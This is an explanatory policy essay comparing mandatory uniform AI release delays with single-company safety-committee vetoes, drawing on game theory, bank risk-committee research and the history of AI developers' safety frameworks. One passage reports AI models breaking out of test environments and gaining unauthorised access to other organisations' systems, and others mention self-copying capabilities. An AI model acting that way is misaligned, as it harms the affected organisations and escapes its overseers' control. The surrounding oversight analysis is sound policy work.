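# Mandatory release delays for all AI developers compared with safety-committee vetoes at single companies

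## What is a committee veto, and what is a uniform release delay?

On 29 September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a White House accord on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Five of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) compete to build the most capable AI models, and the sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells the chips that such models run on. The signatories agreed that an independent committee of each company's board should oversee its safety controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

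The same day, on the Senate floor, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill on AI safety. It would have made developers of the most advanced models give a federal board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, and one objection is enough to defeat a request of that kind. (Both halves of the day are in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).)

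The accord relies on people inside each company to hold back a dangerous model, while the bill relied on a law that applied to all the companies at once. Which works better is debated in AI policy, and the answer depends largely on competition, because a safety committee can stop its own company from releasing a model but not its competitors. Neither the accord nor the bill is a clear example of its approach, however. As Mascellino describes the accord, the committees receive reports and see that problems get fixed, but blocking a release is not among their tasks. Warner's bill was more about letting officials examine a model than about making every company wait.

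### From training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any model can do at the time, so a model that counted as frontier two years ago may be ordinary now.

A statute needs a firmer definition of which developers it covers. An earlier Warner bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), defines coverage by capability. It covers a model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, defines coverage by how the developer trained the system, with a threshold of computing power. A legislature could also cover everyone who sells a model in its market, wherever the developer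 is based. Whichever test the legislature picks, a company whose models meet it is a *covered developer*.

Making such a model starts with a training run on text, code and images, which can take months. The run sets the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse certain requests. Testers then measure what it can do and try to make it misbehave. They check, for instance, whether it gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack, and whether a determined user can get past its safeguards. Company staff do most of the testing, sometimes with outside evaluators or a government agency. The results go to whoever signs off on the release, which often begins with a small group of customers.

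In practice, training and testing overlap. Testers start on unfinished versions, and a bad result can lead to more training, after which the earlier results no longer fully apply. There is often no single day on which training ended and testing began, which complicates any law that has to define when a delay starts.

*Release* means making the model available outside the company, either as a service or with *open weights*. In a service release, the weights stay on the developer's computers and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them, including by removing the safeguards.

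A company can withdraw a model it runs as a paid service, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of strangers have already copied. This difference matters under Warner's earlier bill, which gives a developer that skipped the required government access seven days to correct the violation by taking the model off the market and handing it over for testing.

*Internal deployment* is a company's use of a model in its own work, such as writing code or doing AI research. It comes before either kind of release, can last for months, and can continue after release. A rule about release doesn't cover internal use, which is a gap because a model can do harm without any customer using it. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI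 have disclosed similar testing incidents.

A plain release delay does not cover the development of AI, but legislators could choose to regulate that too. The stated purpose of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from California Republican Jay Obernolte, is federal oversight of both the development and deployment of frontier AI.

### The veto and the delay compared

A *committee veto* is the power of a safety committee at one company to block a release by that company for as long as the committee judges necessary. The members might be independent directors or senior staff. The chief executive cannot go ahead over the committee's objection. A committee that only reads reports and recommends fixes does not have a veto, even if it has plenty of influence. The veto rests on the company's own rules, so the people who control those rules can usually take it away.

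A *uniform delay* is a legally required minimum time between a fixed starting event and release, and it is the same for every covered developer. Suppose the law requires developers to wait 60 days after filing their safety test results with an agency. A developer may then release its model even if the results were alarming, unless another rule prohibits it.

| | Committee veto | Uniform delay |
|---|---|---|
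| Who decides | The committee, model by model | The legislature, once, in advance |
| Whom it binds | One company | Every covered developer |
| What starts it | The committee's refusal to clear a release | An event that the statute names, such as filing test results |
| What ends it | The committee's consent, or the loss of its power | The calendar |
| Does it depend on the model's risk? | Yes, as the committee judges it | No, once the model is covered |

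The last row shows a disadvantage of the delay. A committee that sees something frightening in the test results can hold a model for a year, and it can clear a harmless update in an afternoon. The statute makes both models wait 60 days, which is crude and, in the bad case, far too short. In exchange, the legislature gets predictability. No developer can argue that its model is a special case, and each one knows the earliest date on which a rival that has filed can release a model.

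A company can be subject to both. The delay sets a legal minimum wait before release, and a committee with a veto could hold back its company's model long after that wait ended. The disagreement is over which of the two would restrain a company when money is at stake.

### Access windows, standstills and approvals

People use the word "delay" for three rather different arrangements, and arguments for one of them often get borrowed for another.

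An *access window* is a period before release in which an outside body can test the model but cannot stop its release. Warner's earlier bill fits this definition closely. It would require developers to give the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The NSA would then share guidance based on its testing, which developers could choose whether to follow.

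In a looser version, even the access is optional. In August 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration would share its framework for vetting models before release only with a select group of companies. Those companies could choose whether to take part.

In a *standstill*, the law forbids release until a set time has passed, whether or not anyone examines the model. Similarly, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the antitrust agencies and then usually wait 30 days before closing the deal. A uniform release delay is a standstill of the same length for every developer.

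An *approval requirement* forbids release until an authority approves it. The requirement has no built-in end date, and the authority can refuse. In the United States, for example, a company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

Hawley's bill leans toward an approval requirement. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, describes a mandatory federal review of the most powerful models under the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance. A compulsory review becomes an approval requirement only if a bad result keeps the model off the market. If a developer must take the test but may then release the model whatever the score, the review is still an access window, enforced by heavy fines.

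A hypothetical developer has a nearly finished model on 1 March and needs 60 days for its own testing. With no law, it would release the model on 30 April.

- A 21-day access window means handing the model over by 9 April. Release is still on 30 April.
- A 45-day access window means handing it over by 16 March. Release is still on 30 April, provided the government accepts a version that may yet change.
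- A 45-day standstill that starts when the developer files its finished test results, on 30 April, moves the release to 14 June.
- Under an approval requirement, nobody can name the date.

Strictly speaking, an access window with a set number of days contains a small standstill, because the developer may not release until that many days after the handover. But the developer picks the handover date and can run the window alongside work it was going to do anyway. A 45-day window may therefore add no waiting time, while a standstill of the same length adds 45 days, so the starting event matters at least as much as the number of days. The access clause in Warner's earlier bill has no rule on how close the version handed over must be to the version released, which would leave developers considerable room to start the window early.

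The way a bill is drafted can also make the three hard to tell apart. In the same bill, a developer that breaks the access rule owes at least $100,000 for each day its model is on sale without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance". The access window then starts to look a bit like a licence, because the developer must obtain the guidance to stop the daily penalty, even though it doesn't have to follow it, and how soon the guidance arrives depends on the NSA.

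Legislators disagree about how much discretion officials should have. According to Roll Call, Cruz complained that Warner's September bill would give too much authority to the new board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". A bare standstill is less open to that complaint because officials don't rule on individual models, although someone must still decide which models the law covers. Without such rulings, a standstill also cannot keep a dangerous model off the market permanently, as an approval requirement can.

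### The two claims

The case for a uniform delay rests on two claims, and they need separate testing.

One claim is that a veto at a single company collapses when rivals release first. *Lone restraint* means holding back a model while competitors remain free to release theirs. A developer that does this can expect to lose customers, money or influence to whoever releases a comparable model sooner, and that expected loss is called *race pressure*. The veto could collapse because executives overrule the committee or rewrite its charter. It could also collapse because members learn the consequences of refusing a release and stop refusing, which would be very hard to see from outside.

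Brian Schatz, the Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's September bill, raised a related doubt on the Senate floor. He asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history would really regulate themselves when they could maximise the value of the listing instead. His worry is about pressure from shareholders rather than the pressure from rivals described in the claim about vetoes, and a company could feel one without much of the other.

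The other claim is that an equal legal delay turns careful testing from a sacrifice one company makes alone into a coordinated step that all developers take on the same terms. Under a *common rule*, a limit that binds every developer in the race equally, a company that spends two months testing its model does not fall two months behind a competitor, because the competitor has to wait as well.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, responded to the accord by calling for "fundamentally changing the race dynamics", alongside legal liability and regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Supporters of a uniform delay hope it would change those dynamics, though Pascal was not arguing for a delay in particular.

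The two claims can come apart. If vetoes hold up well under competition, a delay loses much of its point. If they do collapse, a delay could still fail, because a developer outside the statute ships first, or because the developers inside it spend their 60 days on marketing. (Nothing in a bare standstill obliges anyone to test anything.)

There is also more direct evidence about safety committees than about uniform delays. Companies have had safety committees and pause pledges for a few years, so there is a short record of what happens to them under pressure. As of early December 2026, no legislature appears to have enacted a uniform delay for AI models, so the case for one has to rely on formal models of the AI race, draft bills, and waiting periods in other fields.

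## Why might one developer's veto give way when a rival can ship first?

The argument that competition wears down a committee veto doesn't assume bad faith. It can work even if everyone at the company would rather be careful. It rests on four premises:

1. A developer gains something by releasing first and loses something by releasing late.
2. At least one rival is close behind and free to release.
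3. The harm that a hold prevents would fall mostly on outsiders, so the developer doesn't earn back the cost of waiting.
4. Whoever decides on the release counts that cost, whether it is the chief executive or the committee itself.

If all four are true, some models that a committee would have blocked in a world without rivals will go out anyway.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made an early version of the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They describe safe development as a collective action problem in which every company would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. They count willingness to delay a release as part of taking care.

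The premise that releasing first brings an advantage is probably the weakest. Askell and colleagues list the usual advantages, such as customers who find switching a nuisance and early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. But they concede that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from the market's response, and that some economists think these benefits often outweigh the advantages of going first. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which going first is at least moderately valuable.

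The size of a developer's lead also matters, since a developer two years ahead of its nearest rival can delay a model for two months and still release first.

Drug companies, like AI developers, want to reach the market quickly, but they generally don't keep lowering their safety standards to beat each other. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and many victims of an accident may never have bought anything from the developer. A large enough disaster could also cost more than any company can pay.

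Competitive pressure continues after release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe in *Deployment corrections* how a developer could restrict or withdraw a model already in use. They warn that a company that withdraws a model as a precaution may fall behind competitors that care less about safety, unless the industry acts together.

### Hold or ship

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a finished model with worrying test results. Each can hold its model back or ship it, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything each company cares about, including money, influence and not causing harm. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

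| | B holds | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A ships** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to ship a model or hold it back. If B holds, A gets 4 by shipping and 3 by holding. If B ships, A gets 1 by shipping and 0 by holding. A does better by shipping either way, and B faces the same choice, so both ship and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold don't help, because A would still ship even if it were certain that B would hold.

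The payoff for shipping alone might fall from 4 to 2 if customers distrust a company that rushed, or if the rival catches up so quickly that the head start is worth little.

| | B holds | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A ships** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to hold, A now prefers to hold too, because 3 is more than 2. Mutual holding is stable, meaning neither company gains by switching to shipping. Mutual shipping is also stable, since a company that holds alone still gets 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

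Askell and colleagues give a general condition for when holding is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold. A should hold if

*p* × (both hold) + (1 − *p*) × (A holds alone) > *p* × (A ships alone) + (1 − *p*) × (both ship).

With the original payoffs, the condition for holding is 3*p* > 3*p* + 1, which is never true, so no amount of trust in the rival justifies holding. With the lower payoff, the condition is 3*p* > *p* + 1, or *p* > 1/2. A company should then hold if it thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold, but ship if it thinks the chance is 40%.

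Raising the payoff for holding alone also helps in the stag hunt. If that payoff were 0.5 instead of 0, A would need only a one-in-three chance that B will hold. The same change does nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. This fits a more general point in Askell and colleagues' paper, that anything which solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not vice versa.

Whether one company's committee veto can restrain both companies depends on which game they are in. Suppose A's committee has a veto and everyone, including B, knows it is firm. In the stag hunt, B can now be sure that A will hold, so B holds too. In the prisoner's dilemma, B ships and gets 4 while A gets 0, which gives A's executives a reason to get rid of the committee.

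AI developers' public statements don't show which game they are playing. In both games, each company would rather see everyone hold their releases than everyone ship, so an executive could sincerely call for everyone to slow down in either one.

The most informative case would be a company that is confident its rivals are delaying release. Shipping anyway would suggest a prisoner's dilemma, while waiting would suggest a stag hunt. Such cases are hard to find, but sales data could partly substitute for them. Researchers could measure how many customers move to a clearly better model when one developer releases it, and how many stay once a rival has matched it three months later. If most of them go back, the reward for shipping alone is small. Evidence that customers or courts punish a rushed release would also suggest a small reward. Calibrated models of the AI race are meant to replace the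 invented payoffs in games like these with more realistic ones.

Companies' requests to governments are a weaker clue to which situation they are in. In a stag hunt, companies mainly need reliable information about each other, for instance from inspectors, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they need penalties. Askell and colleagues mention that Microsoft called for regulation requiring companies to invest in safeguards for facial recognition. That request seems to fit a prisoner's dilemma better, although a large company may also like rules that its smaller rivals find harder to meet.

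Developers also face each other more than once, so a single game overstates the pressure to ship first. Suppose A and B play the original version at every new generation of models, and each will hold only until the other ships. Shipping alone earns 4 once and then 1 in every later round, while holding earns 3 each time. Holding is then the better choice as long as each company values the next round at one third or more of the current one. That result no longer applies if a company expects a single release to put it permanently ahead, because later rounds then matter little. Askell and colleagues similarly say that very rapid progress could make the race more like a game played once.

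### How a sincere committee comes to approve

The game treats each company as one decision-maker. A committee with a veto is meant to change that by giving the decision to people who care more about harm than about the company's competitive position. But its members can still approve a model they consider dangerous, even when nobody pressures them.

Suppose the committee blocks a release only if

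*r*(1 − *s*) > *c*.

Here *r* is the harm that a hold would avoid if no rival released a comparable model, and *s* is the share of that harm that a rival's release would cause anyway. The hold therefore prevents *r*(1 − *s*) of harm. The company's loss of position from waiting is *c*, measured on the same scale as the harm.

Take *r* = 10 and *c* = 4. If the nearest rival is far behind, *s* might be 0.2. The hold then prevents 8 units of harm, which is more than *c*, so the committee blocks the release. If a rival is about to ship something similar, *s* might be 0.7. The hold then prevents only 3 units, which is less than *c*, so the committee allows the release. The decision changes at *s* = 0.6, even though the model is equally dangerous and the members equally conscientious in both cases.

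A safety committee might count *c* because of profit, but there are better reasons. Members may believe that their company's revenue pays for safety research, or that a leading company has more say over industry standards. If they also believe that their competitors are careless, they would see losing position as harmful to safety in itself. Askell and colleagues describe an extreme case in a footnote, where a company thinks its own system is worse than no system at all but still releases it because it expects the rival's system to be worse. In the committee's rule, *s* would then be above 1, so the committee would approve the release even if *c* were zero.

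The rule also suggests which vetoes would give way first. If the danger doubles to *r* = 20 and *s* stays at 0.7, the hold prevents 6 units of harm, which is enough to block. Competition should therefore weaken vetoes over moderate dangers before it weakens those over the most severe ones. The value of *s* also depends on the kind of harm. It is high if the worry is that criminals will use the model to write malware, because a rival's model may serve them nearly as well. If the worry is a fault peculiar to this model, such as a tendency to break into other organisations' systems, the rival's release may not cause that harm at all.

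A committee's veto is harder to sustain when a rival is only weeks behind, because more of the harm will happen regardless and the company loses more by waiting.

The committee cannot observe *s*, so it has to guess what a rival will release and when, and much of its information may come from executives who want to ship. If the true value of *s* is 0.5, the hold would prevent 5 units of harm, and the committee should block the release. But if executives persuade the committee that *s* is 0.7, it approves the release without anyone having to overrule it.

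Two committees can also lead each other to approve releases without communicating. If each expects the other's company to release, each sets *s* at 0.7 and approves. Both models then come out, so both expectations prove correct. If each had been sure that the other would hold back, *s* would have been close to zero and both would have blocked.

### A committee that need not count the cost

The best answer to this is to change who sits on the committee and what they have to worry about. A law could make the committee independent of the company's management and owners. It could give members fixed terms, so that nobody can dismiss them for an unwelcome decision, and their own staff to run tests and judge what rivals are likely to do. Courts and central banks work on a similar principle. Such a committee would have no duty to protect the company's position and could leave *c* out.

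When *c* is zero, the committee blocks whenever *s* is below 1. In the example where *s* is 0.7, the 3 units of preventable harm are now enough for it to block. The rest of the argument depends on the premise that the decision-maker counts the cost of waiting, and setting *c* to zero removes that premise, at least on paper.

AI offers little evidence on whether a safety committee's veto works in practice, but banks have long employed people whose job is to stop their colleagues from taking profitable risks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked at whether American banks with stronger risk managers came through the 2008 financial crisis in better shape. Their sample was 72 publicly listed bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

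They used annual filings to score the strength of each company's risk management every year. Four of the score's six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer had executive rank, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance and whether it met more often than the average committee.

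Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.64% lower tail risk during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk, depending on the statistical controls. The larger estimate would reduce the average loss on a bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

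That is modestly encouraging for the protected committee, but the finding closest to a veto is the weakest. Banks with strong risk managers at first appeared to have held fewer of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. The result disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for how steeply such holdings rise with a bank's size.

It is also hard to tell what caused what. A cautious bank may hire a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, without the one leading to the other. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following years and didn't strengthen it any faster than other banks did, which is some evidence of this. Ellul and Yerramilli tried several ways around the problem, including comparing each bank with itself over time, and the link with tail risk remained. They still think both explanations matter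 and are very difficult to separate.

### When the law requires the committee

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the crisis, came closer to an experiment. It required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three co-authors compared banks that had to create these roles with banks that already had them, before and after the change. They also compared banks above and below the $10 billion threshold.

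Across 120 versions of the analysis, the new committees and officers were associated with significantly lower risk in 3%, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in 83%. The 3% is no more than chance would produce, and the co-authors conclude that the requirement had no effect on risk.

This is better causal evidence than Ellul and Yerramilli had, and it suggests that a legal requirement alone is not enough. But the two results can both be right. Banks that chose strong risk management before the crisis may have taken it seriously, while banks that the law forced to adopt it may have treated it as paperwork.

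Wishnick shows in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* that the law also left most of the pressure in place. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the rules, told the committees to approve policies, receive reports and keep records. Except on liquidity, it mostly did not tell them to put the bank's safety first. At 10 of the 16 largest banks, the risk committee's charter doesn't mention safety, soundness or financial stability. Independence in these rules means independence from management, and the directors still answer to shareholders. Their pay also ties them to shareholders' interests. In 2023 every director at JPMorgan Chase earned a basic $100,000 in cash and $250,000 in stock, and members of the risk committee received another $15,000.

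Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee under these rules that included many experts. According to Wishnick, the committee tolerated breaches of the bank's internal limits and approved transactions that left the bank more exposed to rising interest rates. The bank collapsed in 2023, costing the federal deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion, and the Federal Reserve took no enforcement action against the bank or its directors.

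Dodd-Frank therefore made committees compulsory but gave their members little reason to ignore *c*, so its failure doesn't show that a properly protected committee would fail too. That failure does count against the weaker arrangement in the White House accord, whose board committees look much like Dodd-Frank's. Real protection would have to go further, and Wishnick discusses two proposals, both of which would need a new law. One is for a publicly chosen director who would observe the risk committee and take over certain powers when trouble appeared. The other is for a whole slate of public directors.

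Members of a safety committee might start to weigh what a veto would cost the company without being told to. Many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century, and their holdings of new and untested derivatives then rose sharply. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) suggests that the risk officers encouraged this because they came to the job aiming to get the best return for a given risk. Kim Pernell, a co-author, said in an American Sociological Association press release that the officers had come to see the banks' safety cushions as a margin for error that did shareholders no good. An AI safety committee could likewise become more tolerant of risk if its members come from AI companies and expect to return to them.

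Banks resemble AI developers in that insiders collect the gains from a risk while outsiders bear much of the loss, and only people with technical knowledge can tell when the risk is too high. But banks have decades of data on loan losses, while AI developers are still working out how to measure what their models might do. Tail risk also measures losses to a bank's own shareholders, so a risk manager who reduces it benefits them, at least in the long run. An AI committee that blocks a release to protect strangers may not benefit the developer's owners.

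The largest difference concerns *s*. A bank that turns down a bad loan avoids the loss even if another bank makes the same loan, but an AI developer that holds back a dangerous model may see a rival release the same danger a month later. The bank studies therefore help show whether a risk committee can resist pressure for profit, but they provide very little evidence on whether its resistance achieves much when competitors continue.

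Even if the law fully protects the committee, a rival can still release its own model. With *r* at 10 and *s* at 0.7, the committee's veto prevents 3 units of harm, and the rival's model causes the other 7. The company still loses 4 units of position, a loss the committee was free to ignore. Investors can't dismiss the committee, but they can move their money to the rival, and researchers who want their work released can move there too.

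## Have developers' own vetoes and pause pledges given way?

Some have, usually because a company loosened the criteria a model has to meet, wrote an escape clause into its rules in advance, or abandoned a pledge before keeping it required much sacrifice. An *override*, in which a committee refuses a release and the chief executive goes ahead anyway, is rarer, and there is one fairly clear public example. Some companies have also held a model back and kept to that decision, at least for a while.

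### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy is a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, and it originally worked through if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards against misuse and theft. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic was to pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies how to govern AI.)

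This was a pledge by management rather than a committee veto, but it was meant to serve the same purpose. As written, it didn't depend on what rivals did. But Anthropic could always amend the policy, and had warned from early on that it might drop key commitments if other developers kept no similar ones.

Several criteria became looser over the next two years, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records. In October 2024, a model's ability to copy itself and keep going without human help stopped triggering stronger safeguards automatically and became a prompt for more testing. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security didn't have to withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees trying to steal the model.

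Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes. It said the self-copying abilities it had first worried about no longer seemed dangerous enough to need ASL-3. It also said the weapons risk at that level came mostly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so theft by a few insiders would add little. These arguments are reasonable, and neither mentions a competitor. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a criterion because it learned the criterion was wrong or because it found it inconvenient.

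The pledge did have some force. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build better classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers) to meet the ASL-3 standard. But the pledge held in a case where Anthropic was able to meet the standard alone and at what it calls reasonable cost.

### The February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the unconditional promise. It gave three reasons in the announcement.

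- The capability levels turned out to be vague. Claude models could pass most of the quick biology tests, which ruled out a strong argument that they were safe but didn't show they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- The safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company. RAND, a research institute, had described the strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

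The vagueness was already a problem. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged on its policy page that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like.

Anthropic argues in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The sincere committee that approves a dangerous model reasons the same way, with a high *s* (the share of the harm that rivals would cause anyway) and a *c* that counts lost position as a loss for safety.

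Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The rewrite therefore doesn't quite fit the claim that vetoes give way when rivals ship first, because Anthropic gave up the promise on the expectation alone.

It's also hard to say how much of the decision was about competition. Vague thresholds would trouble even a company with no rivals. But a monopolist could wait until the impossible security standard became possible to meet, and Anthropic couldn't do that without falling behind.

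### What the new policy promises about rivals

The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. An appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" falls between the two. The first three rows below paraphrase its wording in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The last row describes the case the appendix leaves out.

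| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
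| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close and its safeguards are weak | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in the situation where race pressure is greatest. It has promised to delay only if it is far ahead or its competitors are also being careful, and in both situations it loses relatively little by holding back. The second condition requires evidence that all competitors are being careful, so a single careless one is enough to end the commitment. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

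The delays also apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. In July Anthropic narrowed the trigger by specifying that AI tools don't count if they merely stop progress from slowing down. Even so, by late November Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

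The new policy contains something close to a committee veto. Normally, though, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's regular risk reports and decide what to develop and deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees set up to look after the company's public mission, learn of these decisions afterwards.

This changes when the company relies heavily on what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own models add little danger because other companies' models pose the same danger anyway. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the report. In the committee's rule, this is the case where management wants to use a high *s* as its reason to go ahead.

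That is a sensible place for a check, but the check is weaker than it looks. The board and the trust would judge *s* from an analysis of competitors that Anthropic's own staff had drafted. They would approve a report issued every three to six months rather than each release. The board also need only consult the trust before rewriting the policy.

Later versions of the policy strengthened the trust slightly. Since April 2026 it has been able to call for an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval. That same month, Anthropic spelled out that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it to.

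### Critics and defenders of the change

PC Gamer, a games magazine, ran a headline saying that Anthropic had ditched its defining safety promise because it was basically pointless when everybody else was "blazing ahead". It reported that the company had replaced explicit references to pausing with softer language. That overstates the change, since Anthropic kept a promise to delay in some situations.

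A better criticism is that the old promise was valuable because it applied even when keeping it would hurt the company. If a company withdraws its pledge once it expects keeping it to hurt, its rivals and the government were wrong to rely on it. The rewrite also makes coordination harder in the stag hunt, where B will hold if it is sure that A will. Anthropic has told its competitors that it will hold only if it has strong evidence about all of them, so another developer has to hold first.

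Defenders can answer that a false promise would have been worse. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and made the higher safety levels easy to meet, but it says it rejected this because it would undermine the policy's intent. Instead, it publicly stated what it could not do alone. It also committed to publishing risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which give outsiders more to check.

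Anthropic has met at least one of those goals. In February 2026 it set a target of 1 January 2027 for building an internal system that could match all the participants in its bug bounty programme at finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But meeting the goal didn't require the company to hold back a model.

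The old policy may also have done good that outlasted it, and its pledge may have mattered mostly as an example for others. Within months of the policy's publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish something of the kind.

The defence is convincing about Anthropic's candour, but it concedes the critics' main point, that the company did not think it could keep its own unconditional promise to pause during a race.

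### Escape clauses at other companies

OpenAI wrote competitors into its central commitments before Anthropic did. In April 2025, it revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

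The requirement about overall risk doesn't let OpenAI lower its safeguards just because it is losing customers. In effect, the company has to believe that *s* is close to 1, so that its own release adds almost no harm. But several developers could each believe this about the others, as the two committees did in the earlier example. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment helps, because outsiders should be able to see when it uses the clause.

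In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote more broadly that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Meta's 2025 framework builds the comparison with competitors into its test for stopping development, so it needs no separate clause about them. Meta said it would stop developing a model if the model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe on Meta's list and Meta could not reduce the risk. Once a rival's model offers the same help, Meta's model arguably no longer meets the uniqueness condition.

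OpenAI also has what is probably the closest thing to a committee veto at a leading developer. In September 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated terms that preserve the committee's power to halt a release. Management would therefore find this veto harder to abolish than an ordinary company rule, which gives it some protection against being quietly rewritten, as other pledges have been.

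### The terms of the White House accord

The White House accord might have turned such committees into an industry standard. Mascellino lists four layers of control that the signatories said developers should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.
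2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls as well.
4. The independent board committee, which oversees the other three layers.

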